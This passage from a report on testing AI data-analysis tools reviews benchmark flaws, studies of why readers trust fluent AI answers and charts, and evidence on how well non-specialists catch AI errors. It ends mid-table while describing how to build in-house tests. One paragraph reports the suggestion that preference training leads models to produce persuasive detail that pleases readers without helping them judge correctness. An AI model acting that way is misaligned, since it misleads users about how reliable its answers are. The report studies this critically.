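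The figures don't apply directly to data analysis, but some of the causes do. In the medical conversations, people often left out symptoms that the model needed. Similarly, someone who asks an analytic tool about "profit" leaves out a definition. But the tool can look in the database, while the medical models could learn the symptoms only from the user. A person who knows the business may also notice an implausible answer more easily than a lay person notices an implausible diagnosis.

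The last drop in accuracy is probably smaller for simple questions about data. The medical models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and the users had to choose among them. Someone who asks for August sales gets one number and will probably use it. Little accuracy is lost at this step if the number is right, but the user may well pass on a wrong one. A question such as "Why did sales fall?" is closer to the medical case, because the tool may offer several explanations and leave the user to choose.

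The models in the experiment are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The experiment therefore does not show that the accuracy of a finance department's tool will fall from 95% to 34%, but the 95% is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy its staff will get either.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still worth using. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that the questions people ask a tool at work don't come with reference queries. Benchmarks include them, and often the scores are public too. Every model also gets the same questions, so comparing scores is fairer than comparing two vendors' demonstrations. Jin and colleagues, who also criticize benchmarks, credit them with giving researchers clear targets and a common standard. Their o3 reviewer cost only $0.44 per BIRD question, and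 people confirmed faults in 83% of the questions it flagged, so maintainers could afford to fix many of them.

Organisations can best use public benchmark scores to rule out weak models before running their own test. A model that often fails on clear questions with helpful notes is unlikely to succeed on vague ones without them. If one of five candidates scores 30% and the others score above 75%, the team can safely drop the weakest and avoid a fifth of the testing.

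A small difference in benchmark scores is weak evidence that one system is better than another. CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B were 6 points apart on the original BIRD questions and 29 points apart on the corrected ones. MAC-SQL ranked 14th out of 16 before the corrections, too low for most shortlists, and 5th after them. In the SpotIt study, the stricter test changed the ranking less at the bottom, where the four weakest of the ten systems kept their places. A team should therefore keep any model within 10 or even 20 points of the leader, and test those models on its own questions to choose among them.

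Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a short document stating who wrote the questions, whether each one includes all the information needed, whether it involves a conversation, and whether the model's output counts as the final decision. A buyer can ask a vendor who quotes a score the same questions to learn what the score assumes. If specialists wrote the questions, each question was complete and stood alone, and no user was involved, then the score is evidence about the model's skill at writing queries. It doesn't show whether the tool can help a sales manager who types half a question and follows it with "now just the big ones".

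## Why people take fluent answers for reliable ones

A sales manager can see immediately that an analytic tool's answer is well presented. Finding out whether it is correct takes longer, and many people never do.

One explanation from psychology is that readers find a well-formed answer easy to take in and treat that ease as a sign that the answer is true or its source is competent. A tidy chart also makes the answer look more precise, because a line through twelve monthly points looks like a measurement even if the tool guessed what "profit" means. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. A simpler explanation for much of the trust is that users often don't know enough to judge the content.

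### Ease as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is the ease a person feels when taking in information. Anything that makes a statement easier to read or understand can increase this feeling, whether or not the statement is true.

In the best-known experiment, Reber and Schwarz (*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 1999) showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements were in easy-to-read blue or red, and others were in paler colours such as yellow. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance predicts, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

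The colour of the text has nothing to do with where Osorno is, so the students seem to have used ease of reading as a clue to whether a statement was true. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 typically for repeating a statement. The experiment also measured only true-or-false judgements about one-line claims that many of the students couldn't check, not trust in a source or decisions with money at stake.

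Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, review later work that found the same pattern when other things made a statement easy to process. For example, people thought "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than a version ending in "flock conjointly". People also seem unable to tell why a statement feels easy to process, so a reader could mistake the effect of good layout for familiarity and believe the text because it seems familiar.

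### What a chart adds

The essay *Towards a Theory of Bullshit Visualization* (2021) argues that people confuse "the data" with the truth and so examine charts less critically than written claims. Experiments only partly support this.

In *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong, 2022), 624 people divided event tickets between two imaginary companies that would sell them. Each company presented its strategy in a scatterplot. One plot was clean, and the other was harder to read, for instance because its points were blurred. On average, participants gave 51.8% of the tickets to the company with the clean plot and rated it slightly more trustworthy (3.89 versus 3.68 on a seven-point scale).

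These differences are tiny, though unlikely to be chance. In a separate experiment, people read the altered plots slightly less accurately, by an amount that could be chance, and didn't report more effort, so the experiment didn't confirm that those plots were harder to use. People may have trusted the clean plot more because it looked more professional.

Song, Cho and colleagues, in *Visualizing Trust*, found more direct evidence that a professional look matters. They showed people bar charts of the same data in different styles. Colour made a chart's message seem more credible than greyscale did, while hand-drawn lettering and cartoon-style bars made it seem less credible. An analytic tool normally draws all its charts in the same businesslike style, so the style adds as much credibility to a chart of the wrong column as to a correct one.

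Readers may also trust a chart a little more than the text beside it. In *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation* (2022), readers who saw text with a slant that contradicted the chart gave the chart a median credibility score of 5.20 and the text 5.00. Trusting the chart more helps if only the summary is wrong, but not if both use the wrong column.

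But adding a chart doesn't always make a claim more convincing. A 2014 study reported that even a trivial chart increased people's belief that a drug worked. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) ran four replications with 623 people in total and found that text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to improve people's understanding of the drug's effect slightly.

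The most relevant study for analytic tools is *Vibe Visualizing*, by Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026). Twenty people with no training in data work used ChatGPT to analyse data about films or cars, in 60 sessions. Eight linked their trust to how clear the charts looked, and seven to how well ChatGPT followed their instructions. One participant called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand" and reported high trust, although that person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. Across the study, participants rated their confidence in the output at 3.73 out of 5. Yet 26 of the 60 sessions included a chart that was hard or impossible to use, or led the participant to write down a false finding.

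Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and box-office takings, but with opposite trends, because one chart used the average for each year and the other used the total. Both charts could be correct answers to different questions. Each participant saw only one chart and could not tell from its clarity that a different calculation would have reversed the trend.

These interviews show people's own explanations for their trust, which may be wrong. The study also had no comparison group with uglier charts. Together with the experiments on styling, the study provides reasonable evidence that a chart's appearance affects trust, but not that the effect is large.

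### How well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured readers' confidence in LLM answers. In its main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice problems answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and trivia answered by GPT-4o. The researchers chose many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time.

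Readers who saw the models' normal explanations generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also poor at telling which answers to doubt. The team measured this by how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Readers scored 59–60%, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 75–78%. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors, but little of it reached readers.

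A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at spotting errors. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version.

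Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may have made the explanations too convincing. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Models could therefore learn to produce detail that pleases readers without helping them judge whether the answer is correct.

Readers were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. That knowledge would still be useful in an office, where the reader could ask the finance department.

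All three models are old. Current ones would get many more of these questions right and may also express doubt more accurately. But the main problem was that readers were poor at judging an answer from its explanation, and better models don't necessarily change that.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested which parts of an answer make people accept it. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with prepared responses from a fictional AI assistant. Half of the responses were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Each response came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

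| What the response contained | Agreed with it when it was right | Agreed with it when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the questions. They deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, and each had only two possible answers, so the wrong answer was already more popular before people saw the assistant's response. The effects of explanations and sources within each column are more informative than this difference.

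Adding an explanation increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers about equally good (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7). With the answer alone, 71% wanted to ask a follow-up question when it was right and 65% when it was wrong. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28%. Someone who gets an explanation from a data-analysis tool might therefore not ask which column it used for profit.

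Sources worked better. When an answer came without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and increased agreement with right ones by 6. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and some said that the presence of sources alone made an answer more credible. The closest equivalent in an analytic tool is a view of the query behind the chart, which might not work as well because many users can't read SQL.

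Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and contradictions in the explanation reduced it. One response stated that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, then gave the figures as 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Even with a contradictory explanation, 70% of participants agreed with a wrong answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

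*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several styles of explanation. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged AI answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

| What the group saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
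| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation arguing that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations and displayed reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is less clear than the paper suggests. Seeing the full reasoning led people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy matched that of the group shown both sides (60.4%). Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so a gap of less than about 13 points between groups could easily be chance. The differences for wrong answers are all smaller than that.

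Giving both sides is still promising for an analytic tool, where accepting a wrong figure usually does more harm than double-checking a right one. One result also fits the theory about ease well. When participants said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct, compared with 67% when they said it hadn't helped.

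Tool builders should therefore be careful about adding explanations just because users ask for them. Five people in the Lee study said they would trust ChatGPT more if it justified its choices. A paragraph on why a chart is good would probably increase their trust without giving them better grounds for it. A short note such as "This chart shows yearly totals, not averages" would give them a specific choice to accept or reject.

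### The odds that a clean-looking answer is right

Suppose that a tool answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and presents all the right answers cleanly. The chance that a clean-looking answer is right depends on how the other ten look:

```
chance that a clean answer is right = right answers / all clean answers
```

| How errors appear | Right | Wrong but clean | Visibly failed | Chance that a clean answer is right |
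| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All errors look clean | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| 80% of errors fail visibly | 90 | 2 | 8 | 90 / 92 ≈ 98% |

If every answer looks equally polished, the polish is not evidence that an answer is correct. If an answer had a 90% chance of being correct before the user saw the chart, it still has a 90% chance afterwards, so the chart's tidiness is no reason to feel surer.

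If most of a tool's errors show up as an error message or an empty chart, a clean result is good evidence that the answer is correct. Users can then be right to trust clean answers more than the tool's overall accuracy would suggest.

The share of visible errors depends on the task. It was high in the ParaView tests but is probably much lower for ordinary business queries. As *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) points out, a query that runs successfully may still combine tables or add up values in a way that doesn't match the intended analysis.

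An improvement to the tool can also make its clean answers less trustworthy. Suppose the builder of the tool in the second row makes it retry whenever a query fails. All eight visible failures become clean charts, and half of these are right. The tool's overall accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but the chance that a clean chart is right falls from 98% to 94%, and the number of wrong charts that look fine rises from two to six. Users who had learned to trust clean charts would have no way of noticing that the charts had become slightly less reliable.

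### Fluency or lack of knowledge?

Polish may matter less than these experiments suggest, because people also accept wrong answers that have very little of it. In the Kim experiment, 78% agreed with single-sentence wrong answers, and a full explanation added only 5 percentage points. In the Palod experiment, people accepted 54% of wrong answers that came with no explanation. Even one plain sentence is fluent, and neither study included badly written answers for comparison. But the studies that changed only the appearance of a statement or scatterplot found small effects.

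Lack of knowledge probably explains more. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem. When they saw only the answer, people who said they knew the solution judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for people who said they couldn't solve the problem. The problems people knew were probably easier too, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic were hardly better than others at spotting GPT-3.5's errors (60% compared with 58%). The two results are compatible if knowing the answer to the particular question helps much more than general knowledge of the subject. A manager who remembers that August sales were about £2 million will probably question a chart that shows £3 million, but an equally experienced manager who doesn't remember the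 figure may not.

The nine-word answers in the Steyvers study made readers less confident, but no better at telling which answers were wrong. This suggests that polish isn't the main problem and that plainer output wouldn't help people catch errors. Readers need something to compare the answer with, such as last year's figure or a total from the accounts.

It was also reasonable for people in these experiments to go along with the AI. In the multiple-choice part of the Steyvers study, participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. The AI in these studies was wrong about half the time, much more often than a good analytic tool should be on routine questions. The experiments show that people struggle to pick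 out wrong answers, but they didn't measure how many wrong answers people accept at work.

### When fluency tracks accuracy

Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease of processing is a reasonable clue to truth if most of the statements a person encounters are true. Repetition makes statements easier to process, so in that case the ones that feel easy will mostly be true.

Polish in a report or chart used to be imperfect evidence of care. Producing a clear, well-organised analysis took a person time and usually some skill, and someone who had made that effort had probably checked the figures too. An LLM produces the same polish in seconds for any question, including one it has misinterpreted, so its polish is much weaker evidence that the figures have been checked.

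Some flaws in an answer can still warn readers that it is wrong. In the Kim experiment, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves and none of the 12 for right answers did, so a contradiction was a reliable warning in that set. The lack of one was much weaker evidence that an answer was right. A reader who rejected those three explanations would have had 21 left, of which 12 (57%) supported right answers. Similarly, a user should take it seriously if a tool's summary doesn't match its chart, but shouldn't be very reassured if the two agree.

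People can also unlearn the habit of trusting what is easy to read. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants first saw statements they knew to be true or false. For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. When this group later judged new statements, they were more likely to believe the harder-to-read ones. Users of an analytic tool are rarely told which of its clean charts were wrong, so they have little chance to unlearn the habit this way.

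## What non-specialists catch when they check an analysis

Vendors tell users to check an analytic tool's output before relying on it. The evidence so far suggests that these checks can't replace testing the tool, because people miss too many serious errors even when they are trying to catch them. Checking does have advantages, since a test measures how often the tool is right on average, while a user checks the answer that matters today and may know the business better than whoever would write the test.

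### Looking for mistakes with a warning and a bonus

The most direct evidence comes from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), a study of ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly. None had worked in programming or data science. Each reviewed an AI's answers to eight business questions about a hypothetical TV company, such as why its sales peaked on certain dates and how discounts affected sales.

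For each question, an LLM wrote and ran code, then explained its methods and results in plain language. The participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu edited the explanations where necessary so that they described the code accurately and a lay reader could follow them. This made them easier to check than a real tool's explanations, which might misdescribe the code.

The participants had good reasons to be careful. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The basic pay was $8, and the three best performers received another $6.

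Even so, they didn't consistently find any of the flaws. Many were noticed by only one person, and everyone missed some of the serious ones (those that could lead to a poor decision).

Lack of technical training explains only part of this. Participants identified 79 flaws, 72% of which involved technical content, so they were able to criticise a method. Yet most overlooked that the AI hadn't accounted for holidays when explaining peaks in sales, a factor marketing staff know about. In another task, the AI chose a forecasting model and reported an error score of about 134 million without explaining whether that was good or bad. The score is an average of squared errors, so the typical error was about 11,600 in the company's sales units. One marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" in the method, while a chief marketing officer objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

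The clearest flaw was in the AI's analysis of a pricing question. A manager asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. If the forecast was a 4% rise at $1,000 and an 11% rise at $850 (invented figures), "4%" would be correct for $1,000 but wouldn't answer the manager's question. Five of the ten participants noticed the flaw. Spotting it takes no knowledge of statistics, because the question gives a range and the method mentions only one price.

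Virk and Liu suspected that people missed the AI's decisions because the decisions were buried in paragraphs. In a second survey, with 18 more people, they split each explanation into separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing answer this way found the flaw. The other nine saw the same steps with two alternatives listed for each, since people might accept a decision because they can't think of another one. Only four of these nine found the flaw.

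The alternatives may have distracted people, since many were about technical methods and the flaw was simple. But with groups this small, a gap as large as either of these would arise by chance about one time in seven if the format made no difference. The second survey also used newly generated answers, so the format wasn't the only thing that changed between surveys. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, although the alternatives didn't point to those flaws. Separate steps take little effort and are probably worth having, but it's still unclear whether alternatives help.

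Llama 3.1 70B, the model that wrote the analyses, is much less capable than current models, which would make fewer of these mistakes, though people might be no better at catching the rest. Some of the flaws are debatable. Everyone missed that the AI had kept its recommendations, such as those for advertising, within the range of the company's past figures. Virk and Liu consider going beyond that range an intuitive strategy, but many analysts would defend the limit because forecasts are unreliable outside the range of the data behind them. Half of the first group missed the pricing flaw, which is harder to defend.

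### Errors in the output, errors in the method and omissions

How likely a check is to work depends on where the error shows.

Some errors are visible in the output. In *Vibe Analysis* (Spivak, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a visualization practitioner describes asking an LLM to shade certain states on a map. The LLM left one out. When asked to add that state, it also shaded the Eastern seaboard, and on a later attempt it coloured in the Canadian provinces. Anyone who knows the map can see these mistakes without knowing how the software drew it.

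Other errors, such as the pricing flaw or charting net revenue instead of profit, are visible only in the method. A forecast for the best price looks the same whether the tool tried one price or forty, so the reader has to see the steps, fields or filters the tool used.

Omissions are the hardest to notice because readers have no statement to check when, for example, an analysis ignores holidays. Virk and Liu's participants flagged explicit mistakes more often than missing elements, and nobody named the variables the AI should have added to predict sales. To catch an omission, people need their own list of what the analysis should include. A manager could write down three things that ought to affect sales before opening the tool's explanation, then see whether they appear in it.

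### What practitioners check

Spivak and colleagues interviewed 18 members of the Data Visualization Society in September and October 2025. These people make charts for a living, so they should be better at checking them than most non-specialists. Most said they didn't fully trust LLMs, and one had a rule to "never trust LLM output", but the checks they described were mostly light. The interviews didn't measure what each check catches, so the last two columns of the table below are inferences from how the checks work.

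| Check | Mentioned by | Can reveal | Can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking for visible errors | 8 of 18 | Missing categories, impossible values | A plausible chart of the wrong column |
| Spot-checking a few values | 5 of 18 | Invented or altered values, if they are common | Rare errors, and real values with the wrong label |
| Checking summary statistics, such as the minimum and maximum | 5 of 18 | Many lost or duplicated rows, values outside the data's range | Values attached to the wrong region or month |
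| Running the code | 4 of 18 | Code that crashes | Code that runs but calculates the wrong thing |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 of 18 | Values changed during cleaning | A wrong definition |
| Asking the same or another LLM to check | 3 of 18 | Slips that the model can recognise | Mistakes that models share |
| Reading the code | 2 of 18 | Wrong filters, joins and formulas | A step that should be there and isn't |

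Someone who compares five random values with the source has a 41% chance of finding an error if one value in ten is wrong (1 − 0.9⁵), but only a 5% chance if one in a hundred is. Summary statistics cover all the values, but the minimum, maximum and average stay the same if the tool swaps the figures for East and West.

A chart of net revenue labelled "profit" would pass the three most common checks. The line looks normal, each value appears in the sales table, and the highest and lowest values match the source column. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines numbers in papers written by AI research agents, calls such values misattributed and points out that they pass any check that only confirms a number exists in the data. A spot check works better if it starts from the question. A manager who works out one month's profit from revenue and cost before looking at the chart will find the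 mistake.

One practitioner described a "sniff test" for results that don't look right. The test depends on the person's expectations, which can be wrong in the same direction as the tool. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these agreed with their own initial errors. Similarly, a manager who expects profit to have grown has little reason to question a chart that shows growth.

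Reading the code can expose errors in the method, but few of the 18 practitioners mentioned doing so. Chart-making tools often don't show the code by default, and some of the practitioners worked in programs such as Excel and Tableau and couldn't have checked it. One practitioner said the most common problem was code that ran but gave slightly wrong results, for instance by grouping the data incorrectly, and that the output usually looked fine at first glance.

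These are people's own accounts of what they do, from interviews of about half an hour. They may check more or less than they reported.

### Steps, assumptions and warnings

For *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people analyse data with Bing Chat and found that verifying the results was one of the main problems. Several teams have since built tools that show users more of how an analysis was done.

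*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared two such designs with an ordinary chat tool. One worked in steps and showed the AI's assumptions beside the code for each step. The other listed all the assumptions first, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit any of these, and all three tools let them inspect intermediate tables. The 18 participants, who could read code, found both new designs easier to control and verify than the chat tool.

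The effect on errors was less clear. In 31 of 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while an error remained. In one task, for example, the AI had to find the top-rated Nivea products and could overlook some of Nivea's sub-brands. Participants finished prematurely 13 times with the chat tool, 10 times with the full list of assumptions and 8 times with the steps, a difference that could be due to chance.

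A newer trial found a similar pattern in spreadsheets. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, an Excel assistant that pauses at each important change. Pista shows the formula and the affected cells, and the user can ask a question or edit that step before it continues. Sixteen people used Pista on one task and a plain version of the same assistant on another.

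With Pista, participants explained more fully what the assistant had done and felt more in control. Participants and the tool together found an average of 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75 with the plain version. Participants met 53% of the task requirements with Pista and 50% without it, so their better understanding hardly improved the finished spreadsheet. One participant said they trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check thoroughly. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people should take part in an AI's decisions as it works instead of reviewing them afterwards. Their results support this as a way to help people understand an analysis, but not yet as a way to make it more accurate.

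Warnings give people a place to start looking. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI that monitors the one doing the analysis. It groups the work into stages, flags suspicious steps and suggests fixes. Fifteen people, nine without much technical training, each built two prediction models, for instance to identify customers likely to leave. Five had only the raw log of the analysis AI's work, five had summaries with warnings, and five had the monitoring AI.

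People with the raw log succeeded on 5 of 10 tasks, while each of the other two groups succeeded on 9 of 10. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. All seven failed tasks ran to the 30-minute limit, so the summaries and warnings may have helped mainly by saving time. MUSE's repair options didn't raise the success rate further, but its users fixed more of the flagged problems, an average of 2.8 compared with 0.8 for people who had warnings without those options.

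The most common type of warning, at 56%, was that the AI had assumed something about the data's structure or columns without checking it. Users asked for seven revisions in response to warnings about how the AI had tested its prediction model, which came with an obvious fix, but only two in response to warnings about the meaning of the data or the subject.

This casts doubt on the idea that business users make up for the AI's weaknesses, because the meaning of a column is what they should know best. They might help more if the tool's warning included a question they could answer, such as "Does profit mean revenue minus cost, or net sales?"

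Chen and colleagues also found that the AI rarely made simple mistakes such as syntax errors, even with Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker of the two models they used. Its results often looked complete but contained questionable assumptions or unsuitable data processing.

### Linking claims to the data

Another approach lets readers trace a statement to its source. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) describes documents in which a reader can select a written claim and see the data values that support it. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gives people checking an article the full data table, which they can sort and filter without AI, because an AI's summary can obscure the evidence.

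People who know a subject well seem to want to see the data behind a result. Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use Claude Science, Anthropic's program for scientific analysis, on their own images of tissue. All ten inspected images to judge the AI's work, but none of the 75 visualizations it produced were interactive, and four people opened a separate image viewer. One had asked the AI to check how it had divided an image into cells and received plots and counts, but needed to see the cells themselves. The equivalent for a sales chart would be clicking on a bar to see the invoices behind it. The study didn't measure how many errors the biologists caught.

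*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured what non-specialists catch, though for facts taken from text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 members of the public to judge AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, knowing that 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person could consult the full article, three passages selected by a search program, or another AI's explanation.

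| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the two columns before it and the 30% error rate. The small differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in missed errors is large. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly all the right answers and most of the wrong ones.

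The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage, because Irons and colleagues instructed the AI to justify every answer but told participants that it would check whether the answer was correct. More neutral explanations might do better, but the result still suggests that a tool should show the relevant rows before any argument for its answer. However, people who used the passages rejected about 16% of the right answers. When an answer combined several facts, people judged it more accurately with the full article than with the AI explanation.

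Links can also make people more sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that matches each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers. It marks unsupported claims and, unlike most such aids, is also designed to list relevant points that the answer left out. When 26 researchers used it to edit AI-written text, they trusted the AI less than with ordinary citations (3.68 compared with 4.22 on a seven-point scale). But they kept about as much of the AI's text, and more than half mentioned a lack of time. The tool can also find only omissions from the documents it has, so a similar tool for data could not flag that an analysis ignored holidays if the sales table had no column for them.

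### How many errors get past a check

The number of wrong answers that people end up using depends on both the tool and the check:

```
share of answers wrong and accepted = tool's error rate × share of errors people miss
```

If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its users miss half the errors, 5 of every 100 answers are wrong and accepted. To reduce this to 1 in 100, users would have to catch nine errors in ten, or the tool would have to be wrong only 2% of the time. In these studies, people came close to catching nine in ten only for the pricing flaw, after someone had laid out the steps for them. An organisation that has measured neither the tool's error rate nor the share of errors its users catch can't tell whether its checks are good enough.

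Checking also takes time. Hugie and colleagues cite a study in which 21 programmers spent 22% of their sessions thinking about and verifying an AI's suggestions. A test can show where that effort is most useful. If a tool gets monthly totals right in the test but often misreads "profit", staff can check its answers about profit closely and glance at the totals.

A check is enough for some uses. If someone asks a single question and can compare the answer with a total in the accounts, testing the tool first would take longer than checking. This doesn't apply to questions people ask because they have no other way to get the answer.

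There is still little direct evidence on how often non-specialists notice a wrong database query. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), which studied people who can read SQL, leaves open whether users catch a "quietly wrong query". It proposes planting errors to find out, and repeating the study with people who can't read the query. An organisation that plans to rely on human checks could run a small version of this test by giving staff 20 answers from the tool, telling them that some are wrong, and counting how many planted errors they find and how many correct answers they reject.

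## How to build a test from the tool's own questions

A team can build a useful first test with a spreadsheet, a copy of the data and a few days of work. The team needs someone who knows what the figures mean in the organisation, someone who can work out the right answers with a query or formula, and a few of the tool's users. Nobody has to understand how the model works, because the test only compares the tool's answers with the right ones.

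### Decisions and questions

The team starts by writing down what people will do with the answers. A sales department might use the tool to decide how much stock to send to each warehouse, which products to discount and where to hire. From this list, the team can work out which questions the tool has to get right and which mistakes matter. A sales figure that is 2% off does no harm in a weekly meeting, but naming the wrong region could send stock to the wrong warehouse.

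The next step is to collect real questions. If people already use the tool, its logs contain them. If not, the team can look through old requests to the analysts or record new questions, as Palani and Setlur did for Lexara, their testing toolkit. They had 16 data professionals each explore a dataset with a commercial analytic tool for 15 to 20 minutes while a browser extension recorded the conversation, which produced the 80 requests described earlier. At that rate, six colleagues could supply about 30 questions in an afternoon.

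The team should copy the questions exactly as people typed them, including spelling mistakes and missing details. It's best to pick most of them at random, because the ones people remember tend to be unusual. The team can then add rare questions with high stakes, marked as additions so that they don't distort the estimate of overall accuracy. Users stop asking the kinds of question that never worked, so the logs will contain few of these. Asking a few users what they gave up on helps to find them.

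Follow-up questions make sense only after the questions before them, so a test should keep each conversation together. Lexara stores whole conversations, several wordings of the same request, and labels such as the type of ambiguity. In a spreadsheet, one extra column for labels is enough to show, for example, whether most of a tool's errors are on follow-ups.

Some test questions should have no answer. The data may lack the necessary column, start too late, or contradict the question's premise, as when someone asks why sales fell in a month when they rose. Others should be ambiguous, so that the right response is to ask what the user meant or to state the interpretation used. If every question has one clear answer, a tool that always draws a chart will score too high.

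### Reference answers

The people who know the data write the reference answers, using a frozen copy so that the right answer doesn't change between tests. For each question they record the figures, the definition they used, the filters and dates, and how much rounding is acceptable. They should do this before they see the tool's answer, because a plausible answer is easy to accept once they have seen it.

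Many questions have more than one correct answer. For "Show me profit over time", a company might accept revenue minus cost, or a question from the tool about which kind of profit the user means. It might also accept profit after tax, but only if the chart is labelled that way. Writing down what counts as correct before the test stops people from grading a tool generously because they like it.

A second person should work out each answer independently, since even the published benchmarks turned out to have errors in about half of their questions. Lexara's reference answers came from users' corrections of the tool's output and from earlier research. Two specialists reviewed each one separately, and a third decided when they disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81. Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

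```
kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two reviewers each approve 80% of the answers and agree with each other on 90%. If they had approved answers at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By common rules of thumb, 0.81 is very good.

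A small team can skip the statistic and discuss every disagreement. If two people in the finance department get different figures for August profit, the company needs to agree on a definition before it can blame the tool for choosing the wrong one.

### How Lexara grades an answer

The 16 professionals rated the tool's responses, corrected them, and then compared unlabelled answers from GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and o3. Palani and Setlur turned their comments into scoring criteria:

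| Part of the answer | What Lexara checks |
| --- | --- |
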